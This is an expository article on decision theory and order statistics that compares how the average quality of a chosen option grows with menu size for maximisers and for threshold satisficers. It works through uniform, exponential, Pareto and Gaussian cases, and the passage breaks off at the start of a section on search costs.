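# How the quality of a chosen option changes with the number of options: predictions for maximisers and satisficers

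## What are the two predictions, and why vary the number of options?

Someone choosing among several options can compare them all and take the best, which economists call maximising, or go through them one at a time and take the first that is good enough, which they call satisficing. The two methods give different results as the number of options grows, so an observer who sees only the chosen option may be able to tell which method the chooser used.

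Suppose one agent lists 5 flats and another lists 50, all from the same market, so that flats on the long list are on average no better than those on the short one. A maximiser, who views every flat and takes the best, will usually do better with the list of 50 because it offers more chances of an outstanding flat. Each extra flat adds less than the one before it, but the average quality of the chosen flat keeps rising as long as there are better flats to find. A satisficer, who takes the first flat above a fixed standard, benefits from a longer list only because it reduces the risk that no flat meets the standard. Once that risk is small, the average quality of the satisficer's choice levels off, since the buyer nearly always stops before reaching the extra flats.

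Suppose flats score anywhere from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and the satisficing buyer's standard is 70. If no flat reaches 70, this buyer goes back and takes the best on the list. The maximising buyer averages about 83 from 5 flats and 98 from 50, while the satisficing buyer averages about 81 and 85. The gap between them grows from less than three points with 5 flats, which chance could obscure, to thirteen points with 50.

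Menu size, written n, is the number of options available in one choice. A maximiser examines every option and takes the one with the highest value. A threshold satisficer examines options one by one and takes the first whose value reaches a fixed threshold. The fallback is what a threshold satisficer does when no option reaches the threshold. Chosen value is the true value of the option taken, averaged over many menus of the same size because any single menu may happen to be good or bad.

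Values are independent draws from a distribution when each comes from that distribution and none affects the others, like repeated throws of one die. When n such draws are sorted from lowest to highest, the lowest is the first order statistic, the second lowest is the second, and so on up to the highest, which is the nth. A maximiser always takes the highest value, so the average value a maximiser chooses is the average of the nth order statistic, called the expected maximum.

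### Simon's satisficing

The idea of satisficing goes back to 1955, when Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, criticised the economists' model of a person who knows every option, can put a value on every outcome and computes which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people facing complicated choices perform these computations, and proposed simpler procedures that a mind of limited capacity could carry out. In one, the chooser divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory at an "aspiration level", a term Simon took from psychology, and looks for a satisfactory option.

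Simon's example was a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, so offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory. One objection is that any sensible seller would prefer the $25,000. Part of Simon's answer was that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Simon suggested that when people examine options in sequence, we may assume they select the first satisfactory one.

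Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, breaks this account into a sequential search, an aspiration level and a stopping rule. Wall then adds two adjustments that Simon also described. A chooser who finds satisfactory options easily may raise the aspiration level or consider fewer options next time, and one who has trouble finding them may do the reverse. The threshold satisficer leaves out both adjustments. This simplifies Simon's account, but a definite prediction is hard to make otherwise, because there is no generally accepted theory of how aspiration levels change, as Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) point out in *Simon's bounded rationality*.

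Accounts also differ on the fallback, which is what a satisficer chooses when no option is good enough. In the textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023), an employer interviews candidates in alphabetical order, hires the first who is good enough, and hires the last one interviewed if nobody is. In the lecture slides *Search and Satisficing* (Dean, 2017), a car buyer who finds no good enough car on the whole lot goes back for the best one seen. The fallback matters mostly for small menus, where there is a serious chance that no option is good enough.

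### What final choices leave open

A maximiser takes the best option and a satisficer often does not, but it is hard to tell them apart just by watching what they choose. An observer usually knows neither how much the chooser values each option nor the order in which the chooser looked at them. Simon had already noticed the problem of order. A house seller receives offers in a definite sequence, but for a chess player weighing several winning moves "we have no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined".

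A satisficer who always views options in the same order can look like a maximiser. Suppose a buyer will take the first flat worth at least 70 to them, and always views flats in alphabetical order. Three flats, Ash, Birch and Cedar, are worth 75, 90 and 40 to this buyer. The buyer takes Ash whenever it is offered, and Birch when the choice is between Birch and Cedar. An observer who does not know these values will see a consistent maximiser who likes Ash best, then Birch, then Cedar, even though Birch is worth more to the buyer than Ash.

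Osborne and Rubinstein prove that a satisficer who examines options in a fixed order always chooses as if maximising some ranking. To construct that ranking, they place the satisfactory options first, in the order in which the chooser examines them. The unsatisfactory options follow in reverse order, because the employer in their model falls back on the last candidate if none is satisfactory. The satisficer then takes the top-ranked option on any menu. If the fallback is instead the best option seen, the same result holds when the unsatisfactory options are ranked by value. Conversely, for any maximiser's ranking, a satisficer with a very low threshold who examines options in that order will make identical choices.

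Suppose the order of the flats changes from one menu to the next, and the buyer takes Ash over Birch, Birch over Cedar, and Cedar over Ash. No ranking can produce these choices, because Ash would have to be both above and below Cedar. A satisficer with a threshold below 40 can make them, because all three flats are good enough and the buyer takes whichever comes first on each menu.

Three flats can be offered in four menus: the three pairs and the full set. Choosing one flat from each menu allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 patterns of choice. Osborne and Rubinstein note that only 6 of these are consistent with a ranking of the flats. A satisficer who considers the flats in a fixed but unknown order can produce the same 6, and one whose order can vary between menus can produce all 24. With four flats there are 20,736 patterns, of which 24 are consistent with a ranking, and a satisficer whose order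 can vary can still produce all 20,736.

Satisficing either makes the same predictions as maximising or makes none. Caplin, Dean and Martin note in a footnote to *Search and Satisficing* that it has testable implications for choice data only if we assume the search order never changes. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from "Neuroeconomic" Data*, make the broader claim that if nobody can see the search, any set of final choices fits a model in which people search in sequence, stop at some point and take the best option found so far. For example, someone who picks x over y on one occasion and y over x on another may not have noticed x the second time. Economists usually infer preferences from choices, but Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, point out that when search is incomplete, a choice may reflect ignorance of a better option.

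Repeating the same menu many times is of limited help in telling satisficers from maximisers. Suppose the buyer with a threshold of 70 sees the three flats in random order. Ash and Birch are the satisfactory ones, and each comes before the other half the time, so the buyer takes each half the time. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, show that when someone chooses this way, removing options from a menu never lowers the chance that they pick any given remaining option. This can be tested, but a maximiser whose tastes shift at random from day to day would produce the same frequencies, because each viewing order corresponds to a ranking, by the construction above. Caplin and Dean credit Block and Marschak with seeing in 1960 that ordinary choice data cannot separate changing tastes from changing search.

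One solution is to record the search as well as the choice. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026), in *Decisions over Sequences*, show that choices could contradict threshold and satisficing rules when the observer sees the sequence in which options arrive. Web browsing records are close to this kind of data. A satisficer should buy the last item viewed, unless the search covered everything, and should be more likely to stop after seeing a good one. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, reports that some online book buyers did not buy from the last store they visited, and that the prices they saw did not affect whether they kept searching. Both findings count against satisficing and fit better with buyers who decide in advance how many stores to visit, though Dean warns that the data have little power to distinguish between the models.

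### What a change of menu size adds

Researchers often lack records of how people searched through the options. Varying the number of options lets researchers learn more from final choices alone, using assumptions in place of the missing records.

Suppose first that the observer knows what each option is worth, and so can't choose a ranking to fit the buyer's choices. A buyer who takes Ash when Birch is available and worth more is then not a maximiser, but may not be a satisficer either. Suppose a buyer averages 80 on menus of 5 flats, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 as before. A threshold satisficer with a standard of 68 would average 80, but so would a careless buyer who overlooks one flat in five and takes the best of the rest. Almost any model with one adjustable quantity can fit the average at a single menu size. On menus of 50, however, the satisficer should average 84 and the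 careless buyer nearly 98. Varying the menu size therefore tests the satisficing model, because the same threshold has to fit every size.

Averaging over many menus also means that the observer doesn't need to know the order in which the buyer considers the options. If the options are independent draws and the order is unrelated to their values, the first option to reach the threshold is, on average, as good as any other that reaches it. This holds whether the buyer reads the list from the top, from the bottom or at random, and even if the order changes between menus.

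The price is a set of conditions on the options and on the way the chooser meets them:

1. The observer can measure value on a numerical scale, and the chooser wants what the scale measures. A buyer who cares about gardens will seem to choose badly on a scale that counts bedrooms.
2. Options are independent draws from one distribution, and it is the same distribution at every menu size. If an agent lengthens a list by adding flats that nobody wanted, a maximiser's curve will flatten. If long lists come from richer districts, a satisficer's curve will rise.
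3. The order in which the chooser examines options is unrelated to their value. On a website that puts the best flats first, a satisficer who starts at the top takes the best flat every time and looks exactly like a maximiser. With the worst flats first, the same buyer gets one that barely passes, and on long lists the result gets worse as the list grows.

Everyday choices rarely meet the first condition. Caplin and colleagues note that there is no general way even to define the quality of a decision, so they offered students sums of money written as arithmetic problems. The values came from the same distribution for menus of 10, 20 and 40 options. The third condition can fail unnoticed. Some of the students searched the screen from top to bottom and did poorly when the good options were near the bottom.

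Caplin and Dean (2010) were also sceptical of the method. In *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, they examined a version of the arithmetic task that recorded only final choices, and concluded that such data could neither test satisficing nor recover anyone's threshold. However, their models leave the order of search open, while the third condition restricts it. A menu-size curve supports more inferences because it is interpreted under stronger assumptions, and those inferences are only as reliable as the assumptions.

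A fixed threshold is a different kind of assumption because it is part of the hypothesis under test. One reason to start from it is Dean's result that, if examining each option takes the same effort and the chooser knows the distribution, the best threshold does not depend on the number of options. But Simon expected aspirations to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find, and the thresholds that Caplin, Dean and Martin estimated were higher for larger menus. If the threshold rises with menu size, the satisficer's curve rises too, so a rising curve counts against a fixed threshold without ruling out satisficing in Simon's wider sense.

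## How fast does the best of n options improve?

The best of n options is worth x or less only if all n of them are. Write F(x) for the chance that a single option is worth x or less. When the options are independent draws, the chance for all n together is F(x) multiplied by itself n times:

P(best of n ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ

If a flat is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, a single flat scores 90 or less nine times in ten. The best of 5 flats scores 90 or less 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the best of 50 does so about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

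Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, connect this formula with Simon's satisficing. Their chooser draws numbers at random, remembers the largest so far, and stops when further draws no longer seem worth the effort. In their example, the numbers run from 1 to 10, and the chooser's score is the largest number drawn minus 0.02 for each draw. The average score is highest at about 35 draws. After that, another draw still raises the expected maximum, but by less than 0.02.

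The expected maximum has diminishing returns for every distribution with a finite average. Adding one option to n raises it by the area under the curve F(x)ⁿ(1 − F(x)). Each further option multiplies the curve's height by F(x), which is never more than 1, so the gain from one more option never grows. How quickly the gain shrinks depends on the distribution.

### Uniform, exponential and Pareto values

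When values cannot be negative, the expected maximum is the area under the curve that shows, for each x, the chance that the best option exceeds x:

E[best of n] = ∫₀^∞ (1 − F(x)ⁿ) dx

For uniform values, which are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, F(x) = x and the area is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or n/(n + 1). On a scale of 0 to 100, this gives the maximising buyer's averages of 83 from 5 flats and 98 from 50. The best option's percentile also averages n/(n + 1) for any continuous distribution of values, which is useful for fitting curves to data.

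Exponential values are mostly small, with a few large ones. If their mean is m, a single option exceeds x with probability e^(−x/m). Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025), in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, find the area by substituting u = e^(−x/m), which turns it into m times the integral of (1 − (1 − u)ⁿ)/u from 0 to 1. The fraction equals the sum 1 + (1 − u) + (1 − u)² + … with n terms, and these terms integrate to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The result is

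E[best of n] = m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The sum in brackets is the nth harmonic number. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) derive this sum another way in *The Price of Isolation*, using a method they credit to Rényi. If n light bulbs have exponential lifetimes with mean m, an old bulb is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. On average, the first failure therefore comes after m/n, the next after a further m/(n − 1), and so on, until the last bulb burns for a further m. These waits add up to the average life of the longest-lasting bulb.

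The nth option therefore adds m/n to the expected maximum. For large n, the harmonic number is close to ln n + 0.577, where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is Euler's constant, γ. The best of 10 exponential options averages 2.9 times the mean, the best of 100 averages 5.2 times, and the best of 1,000 averages 7.5 times.

Pareto values have a heavier tail, meaning that very large values are less rare. A single option exceeds x with probability (c/x)^α, where c is the smallest possible value and α is the index, which is lower for heavier tails. The best of n options is roughly the value that one option in n exceeds. Setting (c/x)^α equal to 1/n gives x = c × n^(1/α), a power of n. Besbes and colleagues' exact calculation gives the same power of n at large n, multiplied by a constant that depends only on α. With an index of 2, the best of 10 options averages 5.7c, the best of 100 averages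 17.7c, and the best of 1,000 averages 56.1c.

This analysis requires an index above 1. At 1 or below, even a single option has an infinite average, so the average can't be plotted against the number of options.

### Gaussian values

Gaussian values follow the bell curve. Their expected maximum has no simple formula for general n, but it does have a simple upper bound. Suppose the values have mean zero and standard deviation σ, the usual measure of spread. Let X be the value of one option, M the value of the best of n, and t any positive number. The proof in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) runs as follows:

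1. Jensen's inequality states that applying an upward-curving function to an average gives no more than averaging the function's values. The exponential function curves upwards, so e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)].
2. The number e^(tM) is one of the n numbers that come from putting each option's value in place of M. All of them are positive, so it cannot exceed their sum. Hence E[e^(tM)] ≤ n × E[e^(tX)].
3. The average E[e^(tX)] is the moment generating function of X, and for a Gaussian value it equals e^(σ²t²/2). Together with the steps above, this gives e^(t·E[M]) ≤ n × e^(σ²t²/2).
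4. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + σ²t/2. This is true for every positive t, so we can pick the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2 ln n)/σ. Both terms then equal half of σ√(2 ln n).

Therefore, E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln n). The derivation does not require the options to be independent, so the bound also holds for menus of similar options.

For independent options, the ratio of the expected maximum to the bound σ√(2 ln n) approaches 1 as n grows. Besbes and colleagues show this for a class of distributions with Gaussian-like tails, and the same argument works for the Gaussian. The chance that a given option exceeds (1 − δ) times the bound, where δ is small and positive, is roughly n^(−(1−δ)²). The average number of options above this level is therefore roughly n^(1−(1−δ)²), which grows without limit however small δ is. With enough options, at least one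 is almost certain to exceed the level, which brings the expected maximum to within a fraction δ of the bound.

"Large enough" can be very large indeed. Take the level 10% below the bound. A menu of 1,000 options contains on average only 0.4 options above it, and a menu of a million contains 1.1. On menus of ordinary size the expected maximum is therefore well short of σ√(2 ln n), and a correction is necessary:

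E[M] ≈ σ × [√(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π − 2γ) / (2√(2 ln n))]

*On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random walks, gives this formula and credits the proof to Cramér. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, recommend a different approximation, the value that a single option exceeds with probability e^(−γ)/n, or about 0.56/n. Values in the table below are in standard deviations above the mean.

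| Menu size | Exact expected maximum | √(2 ln n) | With the correction | Value exceeded with probability 0.56/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.56 | 2.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.27 | 3.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 4.88 | 4.87 |

The exact values come from numerical integration. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives a few lines of code that compute the average gap between the highest and lowest of n Gaussian values. The Gaussian is symmetrical, so the expected maximum is half that gap. For a quick estimate, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which is accurate to about 0.01 for every menu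 size I have listed up to 1,000.

As the table shows, √(2 ln n) is a poor approximation for menus of ordinary size. DasGupta and colleagues advise against using it unless n is "fantastically large", and Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, calls it "hopelessly inaccurate" for small samples. An observer who relied on it would expect a maximiser to average 2.15 standard deviations above the mean with ten options. A perfect maximiser averages 1.54, which is 28% less, so the observer would think it careless. With 1,000 options the shortfall is only 13%, so the same maximiser would seem to choose more carefully from longer menus.

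A similar mistake can make statisticians miss real signals. When looking for weak signals among many noisy measurements, they sometimes use √(2 ln n) as the cut-off, because it is supposed to be the largest value that noise alone would produce. In DasGupta and colleagues' simulations, with 10,000 measurements and 60 real signals, this cut-off detected about 6 of the 60. Lower cut-offs, closer to the true expected maximum, detected up to 14 but gave somewhat more false alarms.

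### The three extreme-value families

The distributions so far give quite different curves, but there are only a few kinds of long-run behaviour. If the best of n can be shifted and rescaled so that its distribution converges as n grows, the limit belongs to the Fréchet, Gumbel or Weibull family. Only the upper tail of the values determines which family, because the best of many options nearly always comes from there. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) applies this result to AI systems that generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score.

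Pareto values belong to the Fréchet family, where the expected maximum grows like a power of n. The Gumbel family includes the exponential, the Gaussian and the lognormal (the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is Gaussian), and its expected maximum grows more slowly than any power of n. The lognormal maximum still grows faster than any power of ln n, so growth curves within the Gumbel family can look very different.

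Shen and colleagues work out what these differences mean for a video platform that shows each viewer the best match from a pool of candidates. If the platform keeps only a tenth of the pool and values are exponential, the expected value of the best match falls by 31% for an original pool of 1,000 candidates and by 16% for a pool of a million. If values are Pareto with index 3, it falls by about 54% whatever the pool's original size. In a live experiment, cutting the share of creators available from 70% to 10% reduced viewing time for new content by 12.3%. The smaller pool was one important cause, but the experiment could not show that it was the only one.

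The Weibull family covers the usual distributions with a highest possible value, including the uniform. Besbes and colleagues prove that, for this family, the expected maximum approaches that value as the number of options grows. A maximiser's curve therefore levels off too, so a flat curve doesn't show that the chooser is a satisficer. For example, if one restaurant in ten has the top rating of five stars, the chance that a list includes at least one of them is 88% for 20 restaurants and above 99% for 50. A longer list can hardly improve the rating of the restaurant a maximiser picks.

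A bounded curve flattens sooner when options near the top are more common. Suppose a flat's score is the average of two independent ratings, for location and condition, each spread evenly from 0 to 100. High scores are rarer than with a single such rating, because both ratings have to be high. The best of 5 flats scores 74 on average, the best of 50 scores 91 and the best of 500 scores 97, compared with 83, 98 and 99.8 for a single rating. Besbes and colleagues' results imply that the remaining distance to the top shrinks in proportion to 1/n for one rating, 1/√n for an average of two, and n^(−1/k) for an average of k. When options have many attributes, a maximiser's curve may therefore keep rising over any menu size an experimenter could use, even though every attribute has a maximum.

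The best of n options is also, on average, at most (n − 1)/√(2n − 1) standard deviations above the mean. Gwern lists this upper bound for the Gaussian, but it applies to every distribution with a finite standard deviation. It follows from writing each value as a function of its percentile and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The bound is 2.1 for 10 options, 7.0 for 100 and 22.3 for 1,000, so it soon allows curves far steeper than the Gaussian one.

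Final choices alone are a poor guide to the distribution family. Gwern fitted a straight line in ln n, the shape that exponential values produce, to the exact Gaussian maxima for menus of 2 to 300 options, and it accounted for 98.9% of the variation. Shen and colleagues warn that power laws and lognormals are also hard to tell apart in data. An observer who can measure the options directly should calculate the maximiser's curve from those measurements instead of guessing the family from the choices.

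### What each doubling of the menu adds

Experiments often use menu sizes such as 5, 10, 20 and 40, so doubling the menu is a convenient way to compare these curves. The table shows how much the expected maximum rises at three points.

| Distribution and unit | From 5 to 10 | From 50 to 100 | From 500 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, points out of 100 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian, standard deviations | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
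| Exponential, multiples of the mean | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Pareto with index 3, multiples of the mean | 0.39 | 0.86 | 1.86 |

With uniform values, each doubling roughly halves the distance to the top, so the gains soon halve too. With exponential values, the gain settles at ln 2 (about 0.69) times the mean, because the logarithm of 2n is always ln 2 more than the logarithm of n. With Pareto values, each doubling in the long run multiplies the expected maximum by a constant factor of 2^(1/α), an increase of 26% for an index of 3 and 41% for an index of 2. Each extra option still adds less than the one before, but each doubling adds twice as many options as the previous doubling.

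If the quality of options is normally distributed, each doubling of n improves the expected best option by less than the last, but the gain never reaches zero. When n is very large, doubling it adds about ln 2/√(2 ln n) standard deviations. This gain shrinks so slowly that going from 500 to 1,000 options still adds more than half as much as going from 5 to 10.

An experimenter needs many menus to detect gains of this size. Going from 10 Gaussian options to 20 adds 0.33 standard deviations on average, but the best of 10 varies from menu to menu with a standard deviation of 0.59. With a single menu of each size, the best option in the smaller menu will often beat the best in the larger one. With 100 menus of each size, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.08, so a gain of 0.33 is easy to detect.

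### Options that resemble one another

Flats on one agent's list may all be in the same district, so that a good list is good throughout and a bad list is bad throughout. The options on a menu are then correlated, and extra options help less. Suppose every pair of options has the same correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For Gaussian values, *The graph alignment problem* (2024) uses a decomposition that makes the effect easy to calculate. Write the value of option i as

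Xᵢ = μ + σ√ρ × Z₀ + σ√(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

Here μ is the mean, and Z₀, Z₁, …, Zₙ are independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Z₀ term is the same for every option on the menu, so it has no effect on which one is best, and it averages zero over many menus. Only the Zᵢ terms differ between options. The expected maximum is therefore

E[best of n] = μ + σ√(1 − ρ) × E[best of n independent standard Gaussian values]

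A correlation of ρ between options multiplies the gain over the mean by √(1 − ρ), whatever the number of options. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 options averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.51, about as good as the best of 16 independent options. With a correlation of 0.9, the best of 100 averages 0.79, which is worse than the best of three independent options.

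Negative correlation raises the gain. If one of two options is always as far above the mean as the other is below it, the better one averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.56 for independent options. But a large set of options cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. The lowest correlation that n options can all share is −1/(n − 1), which raises the gain by 41% for two options but by only 5% for ten. More complicated patterns of dependence cannot raise the gain much either when n is large, because the bound σ√(2 ln n) applies to them all and independent options already approach it.

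Equal correlation scales down a maximiser's curve without changing its shape, just as a smaller standard deviation would. An observer who measures the spread of values by pooling the options from every menu would therefore overestimate the maximiser's gain, by 41% if the correlation is 0.5. The pooled standard deviation, σ, includes differences between good menus and bad ones, which a maximiser cannot exploit when choosing from a single menu. Measuring the spread within each menu avoids this error because it gives σ√(1 − ρ), the standard deviation that determines the maximiser's gain.

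## Why does a threshold satisficer's curve level off, and where?

A threshold satisficer's curve flattens as the risk that no option is good enough disappears. Write t for the threshold and F(t) for the chance that a single option falls short of it. All n options fall short with probability F(t)ⁿ, so at least one passes with probability 1 − F(t)ⁿ, and the satisficer takes the first that does. With independent draws, the first to pass is on average as good as any other that passes, so its average value is the conditional mean, the average of all options that reach the threshold:

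A = E[X | X ≥ t]

McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, used the same step for a worker who turns down wage offers until one is high enough. If the fallback yields B on average, the satisficer's curve is

chosen value = (1 − F(t)ⁿ) × A + F(t)ⁿ × B

For the flat buyer with a threshold of 70, A is 85, halfway between 70 and 100. The chance that no flat passes is 17% (0.7⁵) on a list of 5 and about one in 56 million on a list of 50. On the list of 50, the chosen flat therefore averages 85, whatever the fallback.

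This derivation assumes that t stays the same throughout the search. *A simple satisficing model* makes the same assumption for simplicity, but points out that a car buyer who learns that large engines use more fuel may settle for a smaller one.

### Three fallbacks

If no flat passes the threshold, the buyer might take the last one viewed or pick one at random from all those viewed. Either way, the flat is a random draw from below the threshold, so its average quality is E[X | X < t]. The two fallbacks therefore give the same curve.

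Both curves have a simpler form. The mean of all options, μ, combines those that pass and those that fail, so μ = (1 − F(t)) × A + F(t) × B. Using this to eliminate B gives

chosen value = A − F(t)ⁿ⁻¹ × (A − μ)

With one option, the buyer has to take it, so the average chosen value is μ. Each further option multiplies the distance between that average and A by F(t). In the flat example, the distance starts at 35 points and shrinks by 30% with each extra flat. With 5 flats it is 8.4 points, so the chosen flat averages 76.6.

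The buyer does better by going back for the best flat seen. When all 5 flats on a list score below 70, the best averages 58 and a random one averages 35, so this fallback raises the buyer's overall average across all lists of 5 from 76.6 to 80.5. As the list grows, the best of the failed flats gets closer to 70 but stays below it. The distance between the buyer's overall average and A therefore lies between F(t)ⁿ × (A − t) and F(t)ⁿ × (A − E[X | X < t]). Both bounds shrink exponentially towards zero, so the curve has the same limit as the other two.

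Some choosers can fall back on something outside the menu. In Weitzman (1979), *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, the searcher starts with a reward that remains available, such as the wage from a current job. As the number of options grows, the chance of needing the fallback goes to zero, so the curve again levels off at A.

The satisficer's exponential approach to its limit helps to distinguish its plateau from a maximiser's. Going from 10 flats to 20 only roughly halves the maximiser's distance from its limit of 100, from 9.1 points to 4.8. For a satisficer with a threshold of 70 who falls back on a random flat, the distance from its own limit drops from 1.4 points to 0.04.

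The comparison between maximisers and satisficers fails when many options share the top value. If one restaurant in ten has the top rating of five stars, a maximiser who wants the highest rating does no better than a satisficer who has a threshold of five stars and takes the best restaurant seen if none reaches it. Both get the same ratings at every menu size.

### Where the plateau lies

The height of the plateau depends on the threshold t and on the distribution of values above it. For exponential values with mean m, the limit is t + m, because a value that has passed t exceeds it by m on average, however high t is. Similarly, an old light bulb in the earlier example has the same expected remaining life as a new one. The textbook chapter *Applications. Markov Models* uses this property to find the average fortune of an investor who retires on reaching a target. If the gains are exponential,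 that average is the target plus the mean gain.

For Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let φ be the height of the bell curve and Φ the chance of falling below a given value. The slope of φ(x) is −xφ(x), so the integral of xφ(x) from t upwards is φ(t). Dividing by the share of options that pass gives

A = φ(t) / (1 − Φ(t))

This quantity is the inverse Mills ratio. For a Gaussian with a different mean or standard deviation, the same formula applies once the threshold is converted to standard deviations above the mean, and the result is then converted back. With t = 1, φ(t) is 0.242 and 15.9% of options pass, so the limit is 1.525. The table shows the curves that approach this limit, with the maximiser's for comparison, in standard deviations above the mean.

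| Menu size | Satisficer, last or random fallback | Satisficer, best-seen fallback | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.242 | 0.558 | 0.564 |
| 5 | 0.761 | 1.115 | 1.163 |
| 10 | 1.203 | 1.385 | 1.539 |
| 20 | 1.468 | 1.504 | 1.867 |
| 50 | 1.525 | 1.525 | 2.249 |
| 100 | 1.525 | 1.525 | 2.508 |

A satisficer who falls back on the best option seen can differ from a maximiser only when at least two options meet the threshold. If only one does, both choosers take it, and if none does, both take the best option available. With two options and t = 1, both options meet the threshold only 2.5% of the time, so the two curves almost coincide, and small menus are more useful for studying the fallback than the threshold.

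The average amount by which a passing option exceeds the threshold depends on the tail of the distribution. For Gaussian values, it shrinks as the threshold t rises, from 0.53 at t = 1 to 0.28 at t = 3. For exponential values, it is constant. For Pareto values, it grows in proportion to the threshold, because the values above t also follow a Pareto distribution, with t as the minimum. With an index of 3, the curve levels off at 1.5 times the threshold.

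If quality is measured in percentiles, the same formula gives the plateau for any continuous distribution. The options that pass the threshold t are spread evenly between its percentile, F(t), and 1, so the average percentile of the chosen option levels off at (1 + F(t))/2. For a standard Gaussian, a threshold of 1 is at percentile 0.84, so the plateau is at 0.92. A maximiser's average percentile is n/(n + 1), which keeps rising towards 1 as the number of options, n, increases.

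### High thresholds

The curve may level off only at menu sizes far larger than those in an experiment. The next table shows how many options a satisficer with a last or random fallback needs for the expected value of its choice to cover 99% of the distance from the mean to the limit, when option values are Gaussian.

| Threshold | Share of options that pass | Limit | Options needed to cover 99% |
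|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 8 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 1.53 | 28 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.37 | 202 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 3.28 | about 3,400 |

When few options pass, the number needed is about 4.6 divided by the share that pass. This follows from setting F(t)ⁿ⁻¹ equal to 0.01.

Suppose an experimenter uses menus of 5, 10, 20 and 40 options, and the chooser has a threshold of 2 and a random fallback. The average quality of the chosen option is 0.21, 0.44, 0.84 and 1.41, so each doubling adds more than the last. For a maximiser, the same doublings add 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29. The satisficer's curve is steeper than the maximiser's over most of this range and does not level off within it.

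If this chooser instead takes the best option seen when none passes the threshold, the curve is very close to the maximiser's. The two can choose differently only when at least two options pass, which happens on 2% of menus of 10 and 23% of menus of 40. A rising curve can therefore rule out a low threshold, but ruling out a high one requires menus long enough for several options to pass.

### Populations with mixed thresholds

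Researchers often average the choices of many people, whose thresholds may differ. The averaged curve generally differs from that of someone with the average threshold. Suppose option quality follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and half a population has a threshold of 0 while the other half has a threshold of 2. Everyone picks at random when no option meets their threshold. The average quality of their choices is 0.48 with 5 options, 0.82 with 20 and 1.10 with 40. It gets close to its limit of 1.59 only with several hundred options. The people with the low threshold reach their plateau on short menus, so the others account for nearly all the rise on longer ones.

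A satisficer with a single threshold of about 1.08 would have the same limit as the mixed population, but would already average 1.50 with 20 options. No single threshold can produce a curve that both rises as quickly at first and keeps rising for as long as the mixed population's.

With a wide enough range of thresholds, the exponential approach disappears. Suppose values and thresholds are both spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the fallback is again a random option. Someone with threshold u averages (1 + u)/2 − uⁿ/2. Averaging over every u from 0 to 1 gives

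population average = 3/4 − 1/(2(n + 1))

A population with no satisficers, in which half are maximisers and half choose at random, has exactly the same average as the all-satisficer population. The maximisers average n/(n + 1) and the random choosers average 1/2, so the population average is 3/4 − 1/(2(n + 1)). An observer who sees only the population averages could not tell the two populations apart. Separate curves for each person would show the difference, provided that each person's threshold stays the same from one menu to the next.

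Differences in quality between menus have a similar effect, even with one chooser. Most flats in a rich district may pass a threshold that almost no flat in a poor district passes. The average curve then combines a fast rise on the good menus with a slow rise on the bad ones.

Economic models of markets often mix people who search everything with people who stop early. In Boleslavsky and Krasteva (2026), *Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets*, "selective" consumers search at no cost and visit every firm, while "casual" consumers pay for each visit and stop once a product is good enough. If product values were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average curve would be a weighted average of a maximiser's and a satisficer's. With Gaussian values, it would keep rising as long as some consumers were selective, though the rise could be very small if few were.

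But the firms in this model decide how much consumers learn about their products. In large markets they hide every valuation below the casual consumers' threshold, for instance by making a poor match look the same as a good one. Casual consumers then take the first product they see, and can end up worse off than in a smaller market. The satisficer's curve can therefore fall as the number of firms grows, because the firms change what they reveal about their products.

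### Deriving the threshold from search costs

So far the threshold could be any number. Economists derive one by assuming that examining each option subtracts a fixed amount c from the value the chooser ends up with. They also assume that the chooser knows the distribution of values and can go back to any option already seen.

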